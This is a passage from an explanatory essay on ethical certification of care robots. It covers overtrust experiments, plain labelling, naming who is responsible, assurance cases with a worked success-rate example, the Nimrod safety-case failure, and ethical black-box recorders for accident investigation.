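A certificate might make people trust a robot more than they should. Experiments have shown that many people already follow robots without one.

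In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just seen it guide people badly. In a further experiment, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

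In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues had a robot in a home setting ask visitors to do unusual things, such as pour orange juice onto a plant. People rated the robot as less reliable and trustworthy when it had made obvious mistakes, but they were about as likely to do what it asked.

Neither experiment tested a certificate, and participants in a laboratory may assume that the researchers have made everything safe. But Salem's result suggests that a warning could lower people's opinion of a robot without changing how they respond to its requests. A label is therefore weak protection against requests the robot should never make.

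People with dementia may not understand the label. *Where Are We At?* (Callari, Oostveen and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which some patients took robotic pets for real animals and became attached to them. It recommends that carers present such a pet clearly as a robot. For systems used in care, *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends a persistent notice saying that the AI may simulate emotional understanding but doesn't replace human support. Joan might forget this notice as quickly as the ones New York requires.

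A plain label can at least help the buyer. It might read, "This model's battery and arm passed safety tests in May 2026. Nobody has tested how it talks to people with dementia." This is less attractive than "ethically certified", but a daughter could use it to decide whether to leave her mother alone with the robot. Researchers could test the wording by asking buyers what they think the robot can safely do, then comparing their answers with what the assessor tested.

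### Who answers for a certified robot

If a certified robot ignores a widow's hint that she wants to die, the maker may cite the certificate and the certifier may cite the limits of the test. Everyone may end up saying that "the robot decided", even though the robot can't apologise sincerely, pay compensation or lose its job.

Callari and colleagues report that responsibility for machines that make their own decisions is a major unresolved concern for engineers, manufacturers and the law. They cite one philosopher's view that a responsible agent is someone others can sensibly ask to answer for her conduct. A robot with a language model can produce an answer, but it doesn't bear the consequences if the answer is bad.

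The certificate could name the people responsible for the robot. A senior person at the manufacturer would be responsible for the model and its updates, and a manager at the care home would be responsible for the robot's settings and for responding to alerts. The certifier would be responsible for the quality of its tests. Naming these people before an accident makes it harder for each of them to assume that someone else is watching the alerts. Each should be responsible only for what they control. Otherwise, the care-home manager may be blamed for an update she could neither inspect nor refuse.

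A certificate of ethical behaviour wouldn't replace the maker's legal duties. If the robot fails, it might show that the maker took reasonable care, but it might also show that the maker knew nobody had tested the robot with people who have dementia.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants are safe. An expert can learn much more from an assurance case than from a certification mark, because the case can specify exactly which users and circumstances it covers.

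Suppose a maker claims that its robot is acceptable for adults who live alone, don't have dementia and have a relative who responds to alerts. One part of the argument might claim that the robot gets help when a user hints at suicide. The maker would have to support each step with evidence:

| Step | Evidence | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The check recognises the hint. | Tests on thousands of hints, including indirect ones | 95% |
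| The alert reaches the relative's phone. | Trials in homes, including during internet failures | 98% |
| The relative responds within ten minutes. | Unannounced drills, including at night | 80% |

If failures at the different steps are independent, help arrives in time in about 74% of cases (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80). A maker who advertised only the check's 95% success rate would leave out most of the failures. The cheapest improvement might be to add a second person to call, but a test of the software alone wouldn't reveal that.

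Zoe Porter and colleagues extended the method to ethics in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023). In their pattern, a developer argues that a system's benefits, risks, effects on people's autonomy and fairness are acceptable in a particular setting, with transparency supporting these claims. They applied it to a hypothetical driverless taxi service, which shows how to construct such a case but not whether it makes users safer. The "Case for Ethics" in CertifAIEd serves a similar purpose.

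Safety cases have also failed in practice. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. Many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork.

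A maker could make the same mistake with a companion robot, especially if it wrote the case after deciding to sell. An independent reviewer should therefore check the evidence for the argument and also look for evidence against it. In the example, the reviewer might ask what happens when the relative is on a flight. The maker should publish at least a summary of the case, including which users it excluded, and revise the case when owners report problems.

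### A flight recorder for robots

A maker can also prepare for failures that nobody predicted. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a device that, like a flight recorder, would continuously store sensor readings and information about the robot's internal state so that investigators could reconstruct what led to an accident.

A useful record of an ethics check would contain the remark the robot heard, its estimate of the user's mood, the draft reply, the verdict and the software version. Suppose the robot wished the widow goodnight after she said she didn't want to wake up tomorrow. An investigator could use the record to establish whether speech recognition transcribed her words incorrectly, the guard model failed to detect the hint, or the reply reached the loudspeaker without review. These faults need different repairs but might look identical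 without the record.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, Jirotka and others, 2022) gives a fuller specification, in the form of a draft open standard for recording a robot's sensors, motors and control decisions. Either a separate device or a software module could keep these records. A common format would let an investigator examine robots from different makers without relying on each company's own tools.

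The recorder is useful only if someone investigates. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield and colleagues proposed a procedure modelled on air and rail investigations. In one of their scenarios, a neighbour finds an older woman on the floor while her care robot wanders around, and the robot has not called for help. Investigators would use the robot's records, interviews and physical evidence to determine whether the robot caused the fall, made matters worse or only failed to raise the alarm.

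This work provides designs and a procedure, but no published trial appears to have measured whether recorders help investigators find the right cause of an accident or reduce harm in people's homes. Researchers could test the first effect by staging accidents with known causes and giving the records to only half of the investigating teams. The second would take much longer to test, because a recorder reduces harm only if makers act on what investigators learn.

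A recorder in a bedroom also stores private conversations, including those of visitors. The maker could encrypt the records, delete them after a few days unless someone reports an incident, and require permission from the user or a court before anyone reads them. Deleting records quickly protects privacy but makes it hard to investigate harm that builds up slowly. In the widow's case, nobody would know which day's records to keep, because no accident happened on any of the ninety evenings.
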